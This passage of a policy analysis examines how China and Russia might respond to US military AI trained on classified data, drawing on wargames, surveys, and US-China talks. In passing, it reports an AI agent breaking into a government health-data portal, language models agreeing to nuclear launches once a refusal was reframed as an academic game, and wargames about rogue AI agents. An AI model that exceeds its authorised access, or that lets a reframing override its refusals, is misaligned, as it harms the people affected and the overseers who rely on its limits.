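Counter-AI work is aimed at an opponent with AI, so it is also harder to explain as parallel modernisation than a translation tool or a decision aid. Some of it protects China's own systems, and some reflects lessons from Ukraine, but much of it is plainly a reaction to what the PLA expects American forces to use. It does not show that China is reacting to the training plan reported in March 2026, because a PLA drone regiment was already practising against real and fake targets in August 2023. Public evidence about Russia is much thinner, though Russia's shortage of chips gives it an even stronger reason than China to choose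 these cheaper methods.

If the Pentagon stopped training AI on classified data, it would remove one valuable target for theft and one way for false reports to do lasting damage. But China would still have reason to hide its launchers from American satellites, and its spies would still want the original files.

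## Wargames and surveys on AI competition

Outsiders can't watch leaders in Beijing or Moscow decide how to respond to an American programme, so researchers study other people in similar positions. They use wargames, in which participants play officials in an invented crisis, and surveys, which tell respondents about a rival's weapons and ask what their own country should do. American respondents are clearly more willing to build AI weapons when they hear that other countries are building them. No known study has tested this with Chinese or Russian respondents.

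### Games about an AI race

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams compete to develop advanced AI as governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu. In 2024 its facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years. Teams repeatedly made international agreements but found them hard to keep. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal.

The facilitators based their account on their experience of running the games rather than on a count of moves, so it doesn't include how often teams raced, cooperated or attacked. The designers also meant the game to resemble a race and to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Teams could choose to drop out, but the race itself was a fixed part of the game.

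RAND's "Day After" exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. For about two hours, players act as the US president's senior national security advisers, hear about an AI crisis and recommend a response. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at roughly 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

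*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the most relevant scenario. The scenario begins with American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed the AGI threshold and asks for government support. Players often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy rules. They also saw opportunities to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

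That last idea is close to the Pentagon's plan, and RAND published it five months before the plan became public. The American players were responding partly to a Chinese programme, so here the American side appears to be reacting to China rather than the other way around. But the players may have meant only that finished models should read the classified files, not train on them. They were also looking for ways to speed up American companies, and might have suggested using classified data for that reason even without news from China.

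Players who heard the same briefing disagreed about what to do. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder Chinese work, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players also wanted to know whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage, and how much time was left to act. Those who thought being first would be decisive favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

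Wargames are most useful for learning which beliefs lie behind the players' payoffs, whereas formal models of arms races assume a payoff for each outcome. For AI trained on classified data, the relevant beliefs are about whether a better intelligence model gives a lasting advantage and how quickly a rival could catch up. A Chinese official who thinks the advantage would last six months has much less reason to hurry than one who thinks it would be permanent.

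However, no team played China, so RAND's scenario writers decided what China had done, and nobody could respond on its behalf to what the Americans chose. The summary of the six runs also describes tendencies but doesn't give the number of groups that chose each option. Even with those numbers, six runs would be weak evidence. Suppose that five of six groups chose to race after hearing about the Chinese programme, compared with two of six groups that hadn't heard about it. If the news had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

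Two other recent RAND exercises are less relevant because neither scenario is a race between states. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of an exercise about rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs, with 119 participants, of an exercise about a virus made with the help of AI.

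One strength of these games is that many of the players resemble the people who would advise a Western government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. But a German official can only guess what the Politburo would do, and no player in these games risks a career, a budget or a war by choosing badly.

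One series of games put the United States and China in the same crisis, over Taiwan. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, records sessions from August 2023 to November 2024 with people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. Players already had a new AI tool and had to decide how to use it, so the game can provide some evidence about the danger of using military AI in a crisis, but not about whether a rival's programme would lead a state to build its own.

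### Telling people about a rival's programme

Surveys reach far more people than wargames do. In 2025 Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology, to ask Americans about developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 percent supported development and 48 percent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries were developing the weapons first, 53 percent supported it and 32 percent opposed it. The sample was 3,128 adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), so the 14-point rise in support is far larger than sampling error would explain.

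Gallup doesn't present this as a randomised experiment, and some respondents may have taken the second question as a hint to reconsider. A randomised experiment handles this problem better because it gives different people different information, so nobody has to revise an earlier answer. *AI on the Battlefield?* reports such an experiment, conducted as part of a survey of 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons was higher among respondents who were told that rivals or allies were already developing them.

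The political scientist Michael Horowitz described much the same pattern in earlier research. In a lecture covered by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms about these weapons went away when they heard that America's adversaries already had the technology.

The result for allies is more surprising. Fear can't easily explain all of it, because few Americans would feel threatened by a British weapon. Some respondents may have taken foreign development as a sign that the weapon works, or that building it is normal. If Chinese officials think the same way, a successful American model could encourage them to train their own even if they don't feel threatened by it. A successful Israeli or Ukrainian model might do the same, in which case American restraint would remove only one of several examples.

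Other information can push people the other way. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article with one of three messages:

| Message | Effect on support for investing in military AI |
|---|---|
| The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | Little |
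| The race could lead to catastrophic war (quoting Elon Musk) | Agreement fell by 27 percent |
| The race could lead to catastrophic war (quoting Stephen Hawking on the common good) | Little |

The first row is consistent with Gallup because even the people who read no article had already heard that a race was starting. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding an argument to that news, not the effect of the news itself. The other two rows are harder to reconcile with each other, since both articles warned of the same war but only one had a clear effect. The researchers tested three messages on two questions, one about investment and one about cooperation, so the single clear result out of six could be partly due to the messenger or to chance.

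Respondents underrated the AI research of both China and the United States, which GovAI considers the world leaders by almost any absolute measure, but they tended to rate China's higher. Each person rated only one country. Of those asked about China, 52 percent rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those asked about the United States.

Imagining a crisis could make people expect more cooperation. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which about half of 42 volunteers were asked to imagine being a US president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. All 42 then estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation. The volunteers came from a single online channel. With only about 21 people in each group, a gap of up to 15 percentage points between the groups' average estimates could easily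 be chance if individual estimates typically differ from the average by 25 points.

These surveys all sampled the public or volunteers. No known survey has randomly assigned some defence experts to be told about a rival's military AI, then asked them all whether their own country should match it. Public support also matters less for training AI on classified data than for a visible weapon, because a government can start the training in secret.

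### Chinese and Russian respondents

Several surveys include Chinese respondents, but no known survey has told them about an American programme and measured the effect. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in China, the United States, Brazil and Germany. The experiment varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

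*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 in China. The questions covered six military uses of AI, including analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, a task that might well suit a model trained on classified data. None of the questions covered training data.

General enthusiasm for AI predicted support for these uses better than anything else. On the survey's seven-point scales, having the highest rather than the lowest opinion of AI's benefits predicted about 2.7 more points of support for military AI. Being the most hawkish rather than the most dovish predicted 1 more point. In Finland, Italy and Spain, completely distrusting Russia rather than completely trusting it predicted only about 0.3 more points.

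Jungherr and colleagues unexpectedly found that people who thought AI more dangerous were also slightly more in favour of its military use. They suggest a security dilemma as one explanation, in which people who fear AI and expect rivals to build it anyway may want their own side to have it. But these people may simply think AI is powerful, for good and ill, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

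The Chinese sample offers little evidence that distrust of the United States drives support for military AI. Trust in the United States was clearly linked to support only among American and British respondents, and in both countries those who trusted it more were more supportive. However, Chinese respondents may be guarded when answering political questions, and the PLA doesn't need their approval.

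Even fewer studies include Russian respondents. Jungherr and colleagues did not include Russia, and no known experiment has tested how Russians react to news of American military AI. An Ipsos poll in December 2018 found that 59 percent of Russians opposed fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* reports 60 percent opposition in China, with 500 to 1,000 people interviewed in each country. Chinese opposition had risen by 24 points since January 2017, while the Chinese government was publishing ambitious plans for military AI. Either public opinion had little influence on those plans, or the survey answers were too unstable to be strong evidence of it.

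The nearest thing to a survey of Chinese experts is *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which examines 140 Chinese articles. One of them, by an employee of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, cites the American Third Offset Strategy and concludes that China "urgently needs to catch up". This is direct evidence that people in China can use an American programme to argue for catching up. But the employee's company sells military electronics, and nobody can know what the employee would have written if the United States had announced nothing.

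### Language models as players

Some researchers now have language models play the states in wargames, which costs little and allows thousands of repetitions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control as well as escalation. The results show how models behave, which matters if officials take advice from models, but they are weak evidence of what a government would do.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called "oranium". In each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Levels 6 to 8 are conventional military operations, level 9 readies nuclear weapons, and level 10 launches them. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a launch destroys Beta and wins Alpha the game.

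The researchers gave the models the same history of play and changed only the language of the prompt, so any difference in the tenth round had to come from the language. The rest of the title, which recommends asking in Japanese, indicates that the language made a difference. A real government's decision to use nuclear weapons is very unlikely to depend on the language in which the question is asked.

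The framing also affected whether the models took part. Several refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. The game's rules rewarded a launch with victory and included no retaliation, so a launch may reflect either a model's aggression or its understanding of the rules.

### An experiment on secret training

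No known exercise, with people or models, has tested how a rival responds to secret training on classified data, or whether a limit that inspectors could check would change the response. Two Moonshots came closest, but its players raised the idea of sharing classified data themselves rather than responding to a rival that did so.

A useful experiment would put the players on the Chinese side. Each team would get the same budget and the same briefing on Chinese forces, and could train a model on Chinese secrets, spend the money on decoys or theft, propose a limit, or carry on with existing plans. The organisers would then randomly give each team one of four reports about the United States:

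- no news about classified-data training
- a report that the Pentagon plans it, with no details of its size
- an American promise not to do it, with no inspections
- the same promise, with inspections that would catch most violations

If teams trained models equally often after the first two reports, that would support the parallel modernisation explanation. If they trained models more often after the second, that would suggest a reaction, and the budget would show whether they were matching or offsetting. Comparing responses to the last two would show how much inspection adds to the effect of a promise. Teams that held back only when they could check the promise would be treating the situation as an assurance game, while teams that trained a model regardless would be treating it as a prisoner's dilemma.

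Comparing teams given four different reports would take many more teams than any published series of AI games has used. The organisers would need about 93 teams for each report, or 372 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent in the share of teams that train a model. With three players to a team, the games would need more than 1,100 people. Specialists on the Chinese military are scarce, and serving PLA officers are unlikely to volunteer. The organisers could instead use the four reports in a survey of individual experts, which would be cheaper and which Chinese academics might agree to join.

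## Public statements and negotiations since 2023

Chinese officials and state media repeatedly criticised American military AI in 2026. That year, China and the United States also agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. No Chinese or Russian official is known to have publicly mentioned the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data. Nothing the United States and China have agreed to would stop either country from training models on such data.

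### Chinese and Russian reactions

On 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, condemned the "unrestricted application of AI by the military". Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) quotes his warning that "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" weakens accountability and risks a loss of control over the technology. He spoke shortly after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and American forces attacked Iran. Jiang objected to how the United States uses AI, and the remarks Dawn quotes do not concern training.

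Chinese state television took up the same theme in October. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) criticised Hegseth's January memorandum and described the rush towards military AI as enormously risky. Its main example was a CNN report about an American patrol at sea. A chatbot had misidentified an ordinary merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material in an intelligence report, and American forces began preparing to board the ship. An officer then checked the report and found that an analyst had written it with AI. Training a model on real intelligence might make such errors rarer, but it could also make false reports look more genuine.

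The most detailed Chinese criticism is Zhang Aoran's June analysis from Fudan University, which argues that outsiders can no longer oversee commercial models once they move onto classified networks. Researchers, journalists and some members of Congress struggle to get technical details, and secrecy clauses may prevent companies from disclosing whether the military has adjusted their safety filters. Buying from eight companies also makes it harder for any one of them to enforce its own rules. The remaining limit is the requirement that the use be lawful, which the government largely interprets for itself.

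Zhang also argues that human approval means little unless the person has enough information and time and the power to refuse, and the decision is recorded. The Pentagon's figure for Iran was about 340 targets a day. One officer reviewing all of them in a 12-hour shift would have about two minutes for each. The military presumably divides this work among many people, but it has not published how long each review takes.

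For high-risk uses, Zhang wants the military to record the model version, input data, output, human review and commander's authorisation. These records would be less useful for a model trained on classified data. If a model retrieves a false report, the input log will include it. A false report in the training data might not appear there, so investigators would need a record of that data as well.

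The analysis covers American oversight at length but includes very little about China's. Zhang's evidence comes from congressional hearings, court cases and a free press, none of which has a real equivalent for the PLA. The argument about lost oversight therefore applies at least as strongly to Chinese military models.

Russia has made no known official statement about the American training plan. Its state media have covered the US-China talks, but Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) only relays what the American treasury secretary said about them. Russia's silence is only weak evidence that it does not care, because its defence ministry is training its own networks on combat video and may not want to draw attention to the practice.

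### Sincerity and tactics

Jiang may have meant what he said, hoped to slow the United States down, or both. China described similar dangers well before the current American plans. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of miscalculation, lost trust and escalation. She adds that Chinese leaders also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's own security.

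But a government that intends to build military AI also gains if its rival holds back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Jiang spoke during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when criticism from abroad might have helped Americans who already objected to Hegseth's approach. His complaint about "unrestricted" use also leaves China free to call its own use restricted. Meanwhile, the PLA has asked companies for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once.

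A government can fear a technology and still want to have it first. Hegseth wants to win the military AI race, and the Trump administration also wants talks about the dangers. China would give better evidence of its sincerity by accepting a limit that denied the PLA something it wanted.

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their San Francisco summit in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

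The Americans who have written about that meeting were disappointed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that it focused on military uses of AI, but that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, is harsher in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He says the Chinese diplomats complained about American controls on AI chips.

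Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the same talks as professional and constructive. These accounts may all be accurate. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably regard chips as part of the subject, since they affect who can build advanced AI.

Biden and Xi produced a clearer result in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), this took a year of difficult diplomacy. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group.)

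MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments negotiated only when and where to make the announcement. Each already wanted to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. If so, the statement may have reassured both sides without changing what either did. It gave neither side a way to verify what the other did, and it does not cover false warnings of an attack that a president receives from an AI model.

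The second round of talks never took place. Fudan's May analysis says it dropped off the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, according to CNAS, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Before the visit, *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reported that Chinese analysts expected the leaders to discuss channels for communicating about military AI risks, and perhaps to add detail to the nuclear statement. Instead, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI. Fudan University points out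 that it is easier for the two countries to discuss a shared enemy than what their militaries might do to each other.

AI came up again on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The meeting was about trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end. According to Lonergan, the American side proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

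Trump and Xi approved that idea in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. They set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The next exchange is due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". This discrepancy is small, but it is a good reason to be careful with any agreement that only one side has described.

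Xi called for AI to stay under human control. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood the incident channel was already working. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

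A government can warn others about an incident only after noticing it. According to CCTV News (央视新闻), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australia on 10 September. In a military crisis, a delay of even an hour could make a warning useless. Secrecy also makes it harder to warn about models trained on classified data, because a warning that one had failed would reveal that it existed and something about its weaknesses.

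Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes different versions of this understanding, including that humans take part in "any military decisions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

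The broader version of the requirement would cover every target a model recommends, while the narrower one would let a commander meet it with a single approval for a campaign of 13,000 strikes. Either version would allow the Pentagon or the PLA to train a model on secret reports, as long as an officer reads its output before anyone acts on it. The public account relies on Bessent, and no Chinese text is known. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

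It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, and the leaders evidently discussed AI there. But as of early December, no known public source records a separate session between officials, an agenda or a joint document. The understanding Bessent described is the only known result. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

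### Declarations and votes with other countries

The United States introduced a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023. It commits governments to follow international law, test their systems and keep appropriate human judgement over them, but it is not legally binding. CNAS counts 54 other countries that support it. China and Russia have not joined.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in February 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China both declined, less than a month after Hegseth's memorandum. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared accepting tighter ones than their adversaries did.

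The UN General Assembly has also voted each year on a resolution about autonomous weapons. The record of the three powers is as follows:

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | Led it | Did not join | Did not join |
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | Joined | Joined | Absent |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Joined | Declined | Absent |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Did not sign |
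| UN autonomous weapons resolution, 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN autonomous weapons resolution, 2024 | For | For | Against |
| UN autonomous weapons resolution, 2025 (committee vote) | Against | Abstained | Against |

Russia has been the most consistent, opposing new rules throughout. The United States changed the most, from leading the effort on voluntary principles to voting with Russia in 2025. China's record is mixed, and its votes for restraint have required few concessions. It has said it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but one of its criteria for an unacceptable weapon is that nobody can stop it after launch, and few militaries would want to buy a weapon like that.

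Governments are discussing a possible treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva, in a group that works by consensus, so any member can block a text. One of the group's drafts lost its provision for a human check on AI-identified targets, reportedly because of Russia and the United States. Fudan University reported that, as of June 2026, the major powers still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon, what to prohibit, how much human control to require and how to check compliance. The group was due to report to a review conference in November, but its task was only to draft elements of a possible agreement, so even if it succeeded, governments would still have to negotiate a treaty.

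A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover training on classified data, because a model that summarizes intercepted messages for an analyst is not a weapon, even if the summary leads to an air strike.

### Training data in the agreements

None of the published US-China statements mentions training data. The Lima statement is about decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Washington texts are about incidents and exchanges of views. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models "before their release". A military model trained on classified data would never be released publicly, so it is unclear whether such an exchange would cover it.

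The American political declaration of 2023 comes closest to addressing training data. Under it, governments should make the data sources behind military AI transparent to their own defence personnel and auditable by them. This would help the Pentagon find out why its own model had made a mistake, but it would give China no information. The declaration does not restrict which data a military may use.

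### What to seek from China

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China will not negotiate in good faith while it believes it can catch up. He wrote before the May summit that China was about eight months behind in AI, and he thinks tighter chip controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then have more to fear from American AI and would want an agreement restricting both sides. Until then, he would limit any talks to safety and keep export controls off the agenda.

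He cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence. He argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban within nine months of it. China has had no such scare. However, both countries had already signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent. Still, the near-disaster plausibly made both governments more serious about negotiating.

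Verification is a bigger difficulty. McGuire says an agreement with China would be impossible to verify at present, yet he expects China to comply later because it would fear detection by superior American AI. He does not explain how that AI would detect a hidden training run. China might also respond to pressure with theft and decoys, which would reduce its need for a deal, much as cheap countermeasures reduced the Soviet Union's need for one when its leaders faced Reagan's missile defences.

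The gap between American and Chinese AI has also been closing. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmarks in October, down from 15 percent early in the year. McGuire could blame the loopholes he wants to close in the controls. His critics could reply that a shrinking lead makes a strategy that depends on a growing one look less realistic.

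MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want technical experts to meet regularly and compare methods. Topics would include cyberattacks, AI help with making biological or nuclear weapons, and models that invent facts or write faulty code. Neither country would have to give anything up. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action, in which each side adopts a safety measure for its own benefit. MacCarthy and Schonander would have each delegation include both senior officials and people who understand the technology, to avoid a repeat of Geneva.

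This proposal seems the easiest to carry out because, like the sharing of safety methods that Rendall and colleagues suggested, it does not depend on trust. But a better test for whether a model invents facts would also help the PLA build a more accurate targeting model, so American officials may refuse to share it. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out arms control as a goal for these talks, and their proposal would not limit training on classified data.

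CNAS argues that military AI is the easiest subject for the United States and China to make progress on, because both want to avoid an accidental war and they agree on much less about jobs, markets or surveillance. It proposes that experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and that talks expand to conventional forces. The two militaries could discuss, for example, what to do if an autonomous ship from one country collides with a ship from the other, or if an AI system attacks the wrong computer network. CNAS concedes that China has a poor record of keeping its commitments, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity.

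McGuire disagrees that this can go far beyond nuclear weapons, because he thinks there is no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding six months later covers conventional operations, which appears to contradict him, but it requires very little. Commanders already decide whether to start major operations, and *PLA Daily* has promised for years that AI will not replace them.

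Lonergan classes the agreements reached so far as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. The agreements do not restrain AI development, change the balance of power or include any means of enforcement. The Moscow-Washington hotline, which opened in 1963, likewise removed no missiles, but it gave leaders a faster way to clear up misunderstandings.

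By that standard, the incident channel could be valuable even if both countries train models on classified data. If an American model mistakenly identified a Chinese merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, a call might prevent a boarding from escalating into combat. Chinese planners probably fear a model that correctly locates China's missile launchers more, and the channel would not address that threat.

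Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and gradually adding more. James Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, said at the same October event that arms control was an unsuitable framework because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

### Whether American adoption brought China to the table

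Bessent argued in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead, and that its lead was the reason China wanted to discuss guardrails. A supporter of classified-data training could extend the argument and say that building powerful military models will make China more willing to accept limits. The order of events gives this only weak support:

| Date | American move | Diplomatic event |
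|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to talks on AI |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi issue the nuclear statement |
| October 2025 | | China raises AI with Trump |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth's AI memorandum | |
| February 2026 | | Both countries decline to sign in A Coruña |
| March 2026 | Report of classified-data training | Chinese defence ministry's warning |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos | |
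| 1 May 2026 | Classified network agreements | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree to restart talks |
| September 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree on the incident channel |
| 16 November 2026 | Tighter controls on AI chips | |
| 19 November 2026 | | Understanding on human involvement |

China was willing to talk well before Hegseth's memorandum. Even McGuire, who distrusts China's motives, says its government had long sought a dialogue on AI safety. The talks lapsed under the Trump administration, and American officials proposed the incident mechanism in September. The American position therefore changed more in 2026 than the Chinese one did.

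The agreements between the United States and China all came out of meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi, so their dates are limited evidence of what prompted them. The Beijing summit took place two weeks after the Pentagon signed the network agreements on 1 May, but a visit of that kind takes months to arrange. Without the Pentagon's agreements, Trump and Xi would still have met and their officials would still have wanted something to announce.

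A commercial model probably had more influence on the decision to restart talks than the military's plans did. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for restarting the talks. Two contributors to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* also give Mythos a large role. One of them, Lizzi Lee, says Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed.

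This partly supports Bessent, since an American lead in AI seems to have made China more interested in rules. But the lead belonged to a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted a month earlier, and the fear was of cyberattacks, so this is not evidence that training a model on intelligence reports would have the same effect.

Trade is another likely reason China agreed to the incident channel. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI during talks that also covered tariffs, and the two governments were bargaining over American chips and Chinese rare earths, the metals used in many electronics. China could have agreed partly to keep those talks friendly. There is no public evidence of an explicit exchange, but a promise about AI that requires little is easy to make when a tariff cut on about $30 billion of goods is at stake.

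The case that American military adoption of AI was a cause is strongest for the Shenzhen understanding, which concerns military operations and followed the heavy use of AI against Iran. Chinese analysts had wanted to discuss military AI since at least the spring. The United States and China reached the understanding even though the Commerce Department had tightened chip controls three days before the meeting, which fits McGuire's view that pressure and talks can go together. But Trump had his own reasons to want an achievement from the trip, and China gave up nothing that the PLA was known to want.

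A clearer test would be if, soon after an American military deployment and with no trade deal pending, China made a concession that the PLA had opposed. No agreement since 2023 fits this description.

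## What a limit on classified-data training could verify

China and the United States have so far agreed only to commitments that neither has to inspect. A limit on classified-data training would be harder to reach, because a state that secretly broke it could gain an advantage over one that kept it. Inspectors would have to learn enough to catch a violation without learning the secrets in the training data. Existing methods could do part of this at sites a state has declared, but none can show that the state has no secretly trained model elsewhere.

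### Why states refuse inspection

Arms cost money, so two rivals would both gain from a deal that kept the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such deals are rare mainly because of what else inspectors would see while checking compliance. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the rarity, since a state could let inspectors in to show that it was complying.

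A deal needs inspections that are likely enough to catch a violation to deter one. But the inspections must not reveal so much about the inspected country's forces that the other government would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. Suppose the United States needs a 60 percent chance of catching a Chinese violation, but any inspection with more than a 40 percent chance would reveal too much about Chinese forces. No level of inspection would then satisfy both governments. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states without this trade-off could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could allow more inspection.

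Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could count them. They never limited aircraft or armies, because only inspectors could have checked compliance, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein refused to let them into his palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons project, but he lived there and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his refusal as a sign of guilt.

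American and Soviet negotiators worked around the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself, and the final treaty relied on narrower ones. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

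### A model made of secrets

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the banned item is small, quick to make, hard to tell from permitted items and close to other secrets. All four apply to a model trained on classified data. It fits on a portable drive, and the training may take only hours. From outside, it looks the same as a model that only reads secret files, and it sits on the same network as those files.

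A state that had trained only on unclassified text could show that text to inspectors without revealing much. But it would also have to show that it had not trained another model on classified data. That would mean opening the rest of its classified network to inspectors, including the intelligence files that its finished models may lawfully use. Inspectors who questioned those models to test for secrets might well learn some from the answers.

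The ban would also depend on classification labels, which each government controls. Russia has not said whether its combat video is classified, and any government could lower a file's classification just before training on it. A government could also have one model rewrite secret reports as new, unmarked text, then train a second model on that text. A workable ban would have to define the forbidden data by content or origin, and inspectors would need even closer access to check that.

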